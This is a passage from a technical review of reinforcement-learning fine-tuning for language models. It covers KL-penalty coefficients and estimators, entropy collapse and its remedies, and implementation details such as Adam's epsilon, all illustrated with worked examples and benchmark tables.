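where $n$ is the number of responses in the batch and $h$ is a horizon, also counted in responses. For the style tasks, according to Huang and colleagues, $\beta$ starts at 0.15, the target is 6 and the horizon is 10,000.

Suppose a batch of 512 responses has an average KL of 12. The relative error is 1, which is clipped to 0.2. The multiplier is $1 + 0.2 \times 512/10{,}000 = 1.01024$, so $\beta$ rises from 0.15 to about 0.1515. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles after about 68 updates, or 35,000 responses. The paper uses a constant gain of 0.1 in place of $n/h$, so $\beta$ rises by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates. The two gains are nearly equal for the batches of 1,024 responses that the paper used for style tasks,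 where $n/h$ is 0.1024.

The controller is therefore far too slow to stop a sudden jump in KL. Because of the clip, $\beta$ rises by the same 1% per update whether the KL is 12 or 500. The coding run described earlier went from healthy to collapsed in eight steps, and eight updates of this controller would have raised $\beta$ by only 8.5%. Most of the restraint on the policy comes from the ordinary penalty, which grows with the KL even when $\beta$ is constant. At $\beta = 0.15$, the penalty subtracts 1.8 points from the reward at a KL of 12 and 7.5 points at a KL of 50.

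The controller works poorly at the start of training. The KL begins at zero, so the controller lowers $\beta$ by about 1% per update until the KL comes within 20% of the target, and more slowly after that. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach the target, $\beta$ has fallen from 0.15 to 0.054 by then, and raising it again takes another 100. The policy may well overshoot the target in the meantime.

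The method controls the policy's divergence from the reference model. This detail is easy to get wrong when copying the method, because Huang and colleagues describe the quantity as the divergence from the previous policy. Successive policies barely differ, so a controller that measured the distance between them would usually keep lowering $\beta$.

The unit of the KL target also matters. The target of 6 applies to a whole response of 24 tokens, or 0.25 per token. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters with an adaptive coefficient and give their target as 6 per token. At that level, the policy would assign its sampled tokens about 400 times the probability the reference model does, on geometric average. If the code works per token, the controller would spend nearly the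 whole run weakening the penalty.

Haque and colleagues also added safeguards that act within a single update. They whitened and clipped the rewards, skipped any minibatch whose average probability ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights if an update produced infinite or undefined values. These measures are better suited to sudden failures than slow changes in $\beta$ are.

### What evidence favours one over the other?

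Ziegler and colleagues originally introduced the controller to make runs easier to compare, not to cure instability. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The controller makes sense for that purpose because two reward models or two optimisers are easier to judge when their policies have drifted equally far.

Controlled comparisons of fixed and adaptive KL coefficients are hard to find. Ziegler and colleagues used an adaptive coefficient for their human-judged style tasks and a fixed one for summarisation, so we can't separate the effect of the coefficient from that of the task. Haque and colleagues kept all their settings the same across 15 combinations of model and dataset, so they didn't compare the two either.

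The closest test, in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), compares constant and adaptive coefficients on an entropy term rather than a KL term. Test scores were similar, but with the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training and responses grew longer and more repetitive. The adaptive coefficient prevented both problems. This is modest evidence that adjusting a coefficient in response to a drifting quantity can stabilize that quantity, but it comes from one experiment, and KL may not respond to its coefficient as entropy does.

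A fair test would train the same model with a fixed and an adaptive coefficient, using several seeds for each, and compare the policies at equal KL. Otherwise the adaptive run may score better or worse only because its average $\beta$ differed from the fixed value. The reward after the penalty would be a poor measure because it changes whenever $\beta$ does. With the KL steady at 4, the fall in $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.054 raises this reward by 0.39 points without any change in the policy.

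Even with a constant $\beta$, the penalised reward does not fully measure response quality. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) developed an alternative to PPO for summarisation and dialogue. The method did about as well as PPO on the penalised objective, but language-model judges consistently preferred its responses.

Until someone runs such a test, a fixed coefficient is the simpler default for a single run because it keeps the objective constant. An adaptive coefficient is more useful for comparing several runs at the same distance from the reference model.

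### Why published coefficients cannot be compared

Early RLHF projects used fixed KL coefficients that differed by a factor of 100, from OpenAI's 0.1 for news summaries to Anthropic's 0.001 for a dialogue assistant.

| Project | $\beta$ | KL that cancels one point of reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, news summaries (2019) | 0.1 | 10 |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2019) | 0.03 | 33 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 | 50 |
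| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| *AlpacaFarm* (2023) | 0.02 and 0.002 | 50 and 500 |
| Huang and colleagues, Reddit summaries (2024) | 0.05 | 20 |

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.02 worked best and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results. This range holds only for their reward model, because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, as the effect of reward rescaling showed. The values in the last column of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

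Dividing $\beta$ by the standard deviation of the reward scores, where it is known, puts coefficients from different projects on a common scale. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so their coefficient of 0.03 for Reddit summaries stays the same. The 0.05 in Huang and colleagues' 2024 project becomes 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 for their three sizes of reward model. The two projects, five years apart, therefore used nearly the same penalty on the same task, although 0.05 is 67% larger than 0.03. The match is approximate because the two teams measured the standard deviation on different sets of summaries.

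Errors in the scale matter more than they might seem to. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

Doubling the reward scale at a given $\beta$ therefore quadruples the distance at which the penalty balances the reward. With $\sigma = 1$, that distance is 50 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 556 at $\beta = 0.03$. Real rewards are not normally distributed that far into the tail, but distances this large suggest that a small $\beta$ rarely determines where a run ends up. Training usually stops long before the balance point, so the learning rate, the clip range and the number of updates matter as much as $\beta$. That would also explain why seeds with the same $\beta$ finished at different distances.

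### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. Let $\ell = \log\big(\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big)$ be the log-ratio at one token. The common estimators are

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

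Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.30 and token B 0.15, the reference model gives them 0.15 and 0.30, and the two models' probabilities match for every other token.

| Estimator | Token A (overused) | Token B (underused) | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.104 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.108 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.104 |

The true divergence is 0.104, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average and $k_2$ is slightly off. $k_3$ is attractive for a logged curve because it is never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$, which can be positive or negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* averages over all possible next tokens at each position, which would give 0.104 here whichever token the policy sampled.

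### Charging the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. A program can either subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a constant, as PPO traditionally does with $k_1$, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, while two other critic-free methods, RLOO and Reinforce++, put $k_1$ in the reward.

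In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), the authors worked out what differentiating each estimator does. For a single token sampled from the current policy, the average gradients are

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_2] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_3] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta).$$

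Including $k_1$ in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the policy. The estimator $k_2$ is biased but gives the correct gradient, while $k_3$ gives the gradient of the divergence with its two arguments swapped. Using $k_3$ still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but changes the point at which this pull balances the reward.

In the reward, $k_1$ is correct for the whole response, because each token is also penalized for the later drift it leads to. Its negative values are essential, because the resulting bonus of 0.693 on token B encourages the policy to use B more, as the reference model does. Putting $k_3$ in the reward instead penalizes both tokens, and B more heavily, so the update discourages the token that the policy already underuses. The problem is worse for rare tokens. If the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.004 and the reference model gives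 it 0.2, $k_3$ is 45, which at $\beta = 0.05$ subtracts 2.3 points from the reward, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem typically adds 1.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used fresh samples for every update and RLOO instead of PPO's critic.

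| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, higher scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Divergence with arguments swapped | Stable, lower scores |

At $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward beat putting $k_3$ in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science questions for Llama. A further run with $k_3$ in both places, which makes the gradient correct, also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

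The collapse results are convincing because they follow from the algebra and appeared in both models. The ranking of the two stable placements is less certain. Lower coefficients gave higher scores in both, so a placement that restrains the policy less at the same $\beta$ would look better for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues found that $k_3$ in the loss kept the swapped divergence lower, though that is the quantity this placement minimises.

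Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against KL divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems, and the correct gradient and the $k_3$ gradient produced similar curves. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model, so the choice matters little there.

The way the KL gradient is computed matters more when the policy is far from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, differentiating the $k_3$ estimator did little to reduce the intended KL divergence, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

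*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of the $k_3$ estimator but uses the gradient of $k_2$. This gives a less noisy KL curve and a correct token-level gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy. Once a batch is reused, none of these gradients is exact without a further correction.

### Why reasoning work often drops the penalty

Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a per-token KL penalty was critical to stable PPO training. In 2025, many teams training reasoning models left it out, including Yu and colleagues in *DAPO*. According to Shah and colleagues, teams omit the penalty so that the model can explore further and to save the memory that the reference model would take up.

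Both positions are reasonable because the tasks differ. Zheng and colleagues used a learned reward model, which their policy could exploit by drifting. When a program checks the final answer, drift does not make the reward less accurate. The error on the right-hand side of the bound above is then close to zero, so multiplying it does little harm. Reasoning models must also move far from their starting point to learn to write thousands of tokens before answering, and a penalty summed over all those tokens discourages this.

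In most recent experiments, the penalty slowed learning on such tasks. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, compared a coefficient of 0.001 with none, and the reward levelled off when the penalty was used. Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, and the run without a penalty did best. They tried only one coefficient there, 0.1, so a weaker penalty might have done no harm.

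However, a reliable checker does not prevent the optimiser from breaking down. *Kevin* initially tried the KL penalty because its model was producing nonsensical and repetitive text, but found that aggressively clipping the gradient norm controlled this without slowing learning. Dropping the penalty therefore worked in that case partly because clipping still restrained the updates.

The KL penalty seems most useful for reasoning when the samples are stale. Large training systems often generate responses while updating the model, so a response may come from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model this way on arithmetic puzzles, with a lag setting of 5, 10 or 20 and a coefficient of only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss made it stable. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter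 model trained on mathematics at a lag of 10. Periodically moving the reference model can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, offer a possible explanation. Suppose an old policy writes the best response, worth 1, 10% of the time, a slightly worse one, worth 0.9, 60% of the time, and a useless one, worth 0, the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.64. If the update ignores the fact that the samples are old, it pushes each response up by its frequency times its advantage:

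- The best response gets $0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.036$.
- The slightly worse one gets $0.6 \times 0.26 = 0.156$.
- The useless one gets $0.3 \times (-0.64) = -0.192$.

When the samples all come from the old policy, these pushes stay the same however the new policy changes, so the new policy settles on the second-best response because the old policy generated it more often.

With a KL penalty, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response under the optimal policy. Subtracting the average then makes every advantage zero, whichever policy wrote the samples, so the update doesn't change the optimal policy. The alternative is to weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, but that ratio becomes extremely noisy over a long response. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of updates, an update can leave the optimal policy unchanged only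 if it uses one of these two corrections.

The result assumes updates that treat each response as a whole, whereas PPO corrects for old samples token by token and then clips the correction. It also preserves the optimum of the penalised objective, and a larger $\beta$ moves that optimum further from the highest reward.

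## Why does entropy collapse, and when does it do harm?

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, nothing in PPO's objective keeps the policy's choices random. Entropy measures that randomness. At one position in a response it is

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t),$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of real choices, here 4 and 1.2. Training programs report the average over all tokens in a batch, and entropy collapse is a rapid fall in that average.

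Average entropy mixes important choices with trivial ones. A policy that begins half its conclusions with "So" and half with "Therefore" has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position. If it learns always to write "So", the entropy there falls to zero, but the policy can still solve every problem it could solve before. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that changes in entropy can be divided exactly among groups of tokens, so researchers can in principle separate changes in phrasing from changes in content, although most published curves show only the average.

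### Why updates make likely tokens likelier

For each possible next token the policy computes a number called a logit, and it then converts the logits into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that a small update changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),\; \Delta z_a\big), \qquad \Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

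where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the token's logit, $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Entropy falls when the tokens that gain are the ones that were already likely.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only one leads to a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. One update with $\eta = 1$ has the following effect.

| Correct token | Advantages | New probabilities | Entropy |
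|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.764, 0.154, 0.082 | 0.80 → 0.70 |
| The rarest | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 | 0.80 → 0.83 |

The fall in the first row is about three times the rise in the second. The rare token has the larger advantage, but the policy samples it only a tenth of the time, so its logit rises by 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the likely token.

The effect then reinforces itself, because the next batch contains more of the likely token and fewer alternatives, so training is less likely to reveal that an alternative is better. Liu and colleagues describe this loop as a main reason entropy keeps falling once it starts to fall.

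On problems that a language model can already solve, its high-probability choices are usually right, so the covariance tends to be positive. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single action. It stayed positive throughout, was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, and followed the rate at which entropy fell. This agreement is useful evidence because the derivation assumes that every context has its own logits, which isn't true of a neural network. The run didn't use PPO's clipped loss, which means that entropy can fall steadily without clipping.

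Noise can lower entropy too. If random updates move a 50–50 choice to either 60–40 or 40–60, entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673, even though neither option is better. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes collapse to variance that accumulates over long runs, and lists clipping, network architecture and training dynamics as explanations that other researchers have proposed. These causes are compatible, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

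### How closely accuracy follows entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems that a program could check. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, more than 90% of each had occurred.

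Validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ fitted a simple curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with two constants for each combination of model and data. The curve implies a ceiling of $b - a$, which the policy reaches when its entropy is zero. With invented values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy would be 31% at an entropy of 0.5, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A policy that had reached 0.1 would therefore have only three points left to gain.

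Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps and used it to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on coding. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, three algorithms without PPO's critic, followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

This could help a team decide when to stop a run, but it doesn't show that entropy limits accuracy. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will fit a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. Accuracy may level off because the policy has stopped exploring, or entropy may level off because the policy has learned what it can from the training problems. Cui and colleagues also point out that the relation isn't universal, since different patterns appeared in projects that used other starting models or responses from other policies.

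### How symmetric clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO's clip limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it allows a much smaller absolute change for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual clip setting of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage loses its gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above 1, so its probability can rise to 0.999 without being clipped.

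If each round of training raised a useful token's probability exactly to the clip limit, the probability would take 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. The limit is looser in practice, but the tokens that reached the upper limit in Yu and colleagues' runs had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with the example.

Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 0.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.2, because widening the lower limit would let the policy push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128 in one round, and 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22. With this change, entropy stopped collapsing and the sampled responses became more varied.

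The effect on accuracy was modest. Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured the score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving truncated responses out of the loss | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| + replacing prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

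Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, which is less than one problem out of 30, and its measured gain might have been larger or smaller if the changes had been added in a different order. The largest gain came from the last change, which deals with a consequence of low entropy. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all of its responses get the same reward.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, on mathematics problems with both real and random rewards. Real rewards also lowered entropy on their own, which the paper attributes to the policy learning to avoid incorrect reasoning.

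How much Clip-Higher can help depends on how often a team reuses its samples. Yu and colleagues took 16 gradient steps per batch, which lets the ratio move away from 1. With a single step per batch, the clip has no effect. Liu and colleagues found that raising the upper limit reduced the fall in entropy in models already trained to follow instructions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the same change helped retain entropy during unusually long training.

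### Why entropy bonuses are hard to tune

The older remedy is to reward entropy directly with a bonus. Zheng and colleagues tried this in preference tuning in 2023, and limited the bonus with a threshold because an optimiser will otherwise push it as high as it can. Changing the threshold by only 10% made training fail. A correctly configured bonus worked, but they found no obvious advantage over the KL penalty and recommended the penalty instead.

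Cui and colleagues had similar trouble on mathematics. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the policy was no more accurate than the other baselines. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

Vocabulary size is one likely reason for this sensitivity. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.99. If the remaining 1% belongs to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056. If it is spread evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the entropy is 0.148. The entropy bonus is therefore larger in the second case, even though a 500-token response with that distribution at every position would contain about five irrelevant tokens. This fits the varied gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote under an entropy bonus.

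An adaptive coefficient needs less tuning because it applies the entropy bonus only when entropy gets too low. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that keeps entropy above a chosen threshold. One threshold it used was the starting model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts, 0.3657. This is a sensible target, but the bonus still rewards useless alternatives as well as useful ones.

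### Limiting the tokens that lower entropy most

Cui and colleagues proposed acting on individual tokens instead. They give each token $i$ in a batch the score

$$c_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The average of $c_i$ is the covariance that drives entropy down. A few tokens dominate it: at the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

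Their two methods limit the updates from such tokens:

- **Clip-Cov** picks tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, until it has 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the gradient.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises any movement away from the policy that sampled them. It applied to 0.2% of tokens at 7 billion parameters and 0.02% at 32 billion.

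A high score can come from a likely token in a good response or a rare token in a bad one, but the outliers are probably mostly rare tokens. The average of $\log \pi_\theta$ is minus the entropy $H$, so even a token with a probability of 1 has a log-probability only $H$ above the average. At an entropy of 0.37, that token would need an advantage of about 2.7 to score 1, which is more than a group of eight right-or-wrong responses can produce. A token with a probability of 0.1 in a response with an advantage of −1 scores 1.9. At entropies this low, Clip-Cov therefore works mainly by stopping the policy from suppressing rare tokens in wrong answers. Many of those tokens may be harmless, because a wrong answer can contain mostly sound reasoning.

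Cui and colleagues compared both methods with plain GRPO and with Clip-Higher. The last column is the plain average of their seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 39.1 |
| 7B | Clip-Higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 39.8 |
| 7B | Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B | KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 41.1 |
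| 32B | GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.2 |
| 32B | Clip-Higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B | Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.6 |
| 32B | KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 51.6 |

Cui and colleagues' published averages differ from these by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov slightly ahead at 7B, so the ranking of the two methods at that size is not reliable. Both methods beat GRPO at both sizes, with larger gains at 32B. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. But KL-Cov also removes PPO's ordinary clip, so comparing it with GRPO tests two changes at once.

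Later experience with Clip-Cov is mixed. Verma used it to train an agent after several other attempts to control entropy had failed, and entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several critic-free methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters. In its 7B run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% 400 steps later and never recovered. Responses ran to the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every response had failed, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

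Other proposals change when or where to intervene. *STARE* (2026) reweights each token's advantage according to how surprising the token is. It also notes that sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities during generation, delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) argues that existing clipping methods are too inflexible to regulate entropy well.

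*Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, intervenes only when entropy falls for a sustained period while the reward is flat. Training then restarts from the last checkpoint before the fall, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The reasoning is that a bonus applied from the start would disrupt learning that was going well. A policy that has finished learning would also trigger the rule, since its entropy is low and its reward is flat. If the reward climbs past its old plateau after the restart, the policy had not finished learning, but this doesn't show that low entropy caused the plateau, because the learning rate changed as well.

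### Is low entropy the cause of failure?

A policy should become more certain about a problem as it learns to solve it, so some loss of entropy is a sign of success. Several results show that low entropy is not harmful in itself. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training. Its models still scored 61.0% on MATH-500 at 3B and 71.0% at 7B, and accuracy did not follow entropy across the methods tested. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that deliberately minimised entropy and improved performance.

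The remedies are a better test of whether low entropy limits accuracy, because they change entropy deliberately. If low entropy were the limit, any method that kept entropy up should have helped. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance methods raised accuracy, the entropy bonus made little difference, and the KL penalty lowered accuracy. They also found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. Performance seems to depend on which alternatives a method preserves, and total entropy is a poor measure of that.

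Sudden training collapse often comes with rising entropy, whereas in entropy collapse, entropy falls. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* found that entropy rose sharply at the onset of reward collapse in both models and on both datasets it tested. Entropy also rose sharply in the coding run that stopped learning at step 17.

The same paper went beyond correlation by estimating how much each token's update would change entropy, then suppressing some of those updates. Suppressing the updates that raised entropy most made collapse-prone runs more stable, while suppressing those that lowered it most made the runs collapse sooner.

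Clip-Cov removes the tokens that lower entropy most, so although it protects exploration in a run with falling entropy, it could hasten the breakdown of a run whose entropy is rising. The 7B failure with Clip-Cov is consistent with this but doesn't establish the cause. *DAPO* reports that very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. It also reports that averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses made entropy and length grow unhealthily, because long, bad responses received too little penalty per token.

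Entropy is most useful when read alongside reward and validation accuracy. Falling entropy is not a problem while accuracy is rising, but if accuracy is stuck below what similar models achieve, it suggests that the policy has stopped exploring enough. A sharp rise in entropy is a reason to check whether training has broken down.

### Lost exploration and lost variety

Low entropy harms training and the finished model in different ways. During training, the policy can't learn from a solution it never samples. If a correct approach appears in 1% of responses, a group of eight responses contains it 7.7% of the time. If its frequency falls to 0.1%, that drops to 0.8%, and the policy may finish training without ever being rewarded for it, which lowers final accuracy.

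A finished model may instead answer accurately but always in the same way. Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show this, so researchers also measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, *DAPO* had the highest 7B accuracy on MATH-500, 77.2%, when the model always chose its most probable token. On pass@64, however, it scored 92.6%, below KL-Cov at 94.0% and another method, EP-GRPO, at 94.8%. The best method therefore depends on whether a user will take one answer or many, although the larger gap is only 11 problems out of 500.

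A policy can lose variety even when the alternatives are equally good. Suppose it uses one correct method half the time and another a fifth of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Both methods have an advantage of 0.3. The update shown earlier, again with $\eta = 1$, raises the first method's logit by 0.15 and the second's by 0.06, because the policy samples the first more often. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 2.5 to 2.7 in one step. Over thousands of steps, the policy can end up using only the more common method.

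A KL penalty opposes that drift. At the optimum of the penalised objective, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model. Reasoning projects that drop the penalty lose this protection. This may do little harm on a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it does more on requests for a story or a list of ideas, where users may want several different responses.

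Most of the evidence on entropy comes from reasoning tasks and from methods without a critic. The covariance result and the clipping argument should also apply to PPO, which updates the policy in nearly the same way. Yu and colleagues saw entropy collapse in their first experiments with both PPO and GRPO. The link between entropy and accuracy may not hold in preference tuning, because the reward itself can be wrong.

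Zheng and colleagues' over-optimised runs, which produced increasingly predictable text, are an example. More exploration would not have corrected the reward model, and might have led the policy sooner to a flaw that gave higher reward. Their measure, perplexity, is only an indirect sign of lost variety because it reflects how predictable each response is, not how much responses to the same prompt differ.

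Once an alternative has become extremely unlikely, changing the sampling settings can do little to make it likely again. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only increases odds of one in a million to one in 10,000.

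## How much can code and numerical precision change a run?

Two programs can implement the same PPO equations and train very different policies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed this with simulated robots in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They compared PPO with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the TRPO code lacked, including reward scaling, a falling learning rate and a special weight initialisation. They trained both algorithms with and without such additions and averaged each reported reward over at least 80 trained policies.

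| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO, which includes the code additions, beat plain TRPO, which lacks them, by 501 points on Walker2d. PPO's lead shrank to 242 points when both had the additions, and TRPO led by 56 when neither did. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO. Much of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from code rather than from its clipped objective. These policies were tiny networks, so the same additions may not matter for language models, but other code details do.

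### One constant in the Adam optimiser

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser to turn gradients into parameter updates. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, $m_t$, and of its square, $v_t$, with decay rates $b_1$ and $b_2$. It divides $m_t$ by the square root of $v_t$, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. A small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by zero.

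Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so Adam also corrects for that. PyTorch adds $\varepsilon$ after correcting $v_t$, while TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, the updates at step $t$ are

$$\text{PyTorch: } -\alpha\, c_t\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } -\alpha\, c_t\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

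where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $c_t = \sqrt{1-b_2^t}/(1-b_1^t)$. With the usual $b_2 = 0.999$, the extra factor in PyTorch's denominator is 0.03 at the first step, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The same setting of $\varepsilon$ is therefore about 32 times smaller in effect at PyTorch's first step, and the difference fades as training goes on.

A smaller denominator makes the update larger, mainly for parameters with tiny gradients. At the first step, the update for a gradient $g$ has size $\alpha|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ in PyTorch and $\alpha|g|/(|g|+31.6\,\varepsilon)$ in TensorFlow. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a gradient of 0.01, the two updates are nearly equal, at $0.999\alpha$ and $0.969\alpha$. With a gradient of $10^{-5}$, they are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.031\alpha$, so PyTorch moves the parameter 16 times as far.

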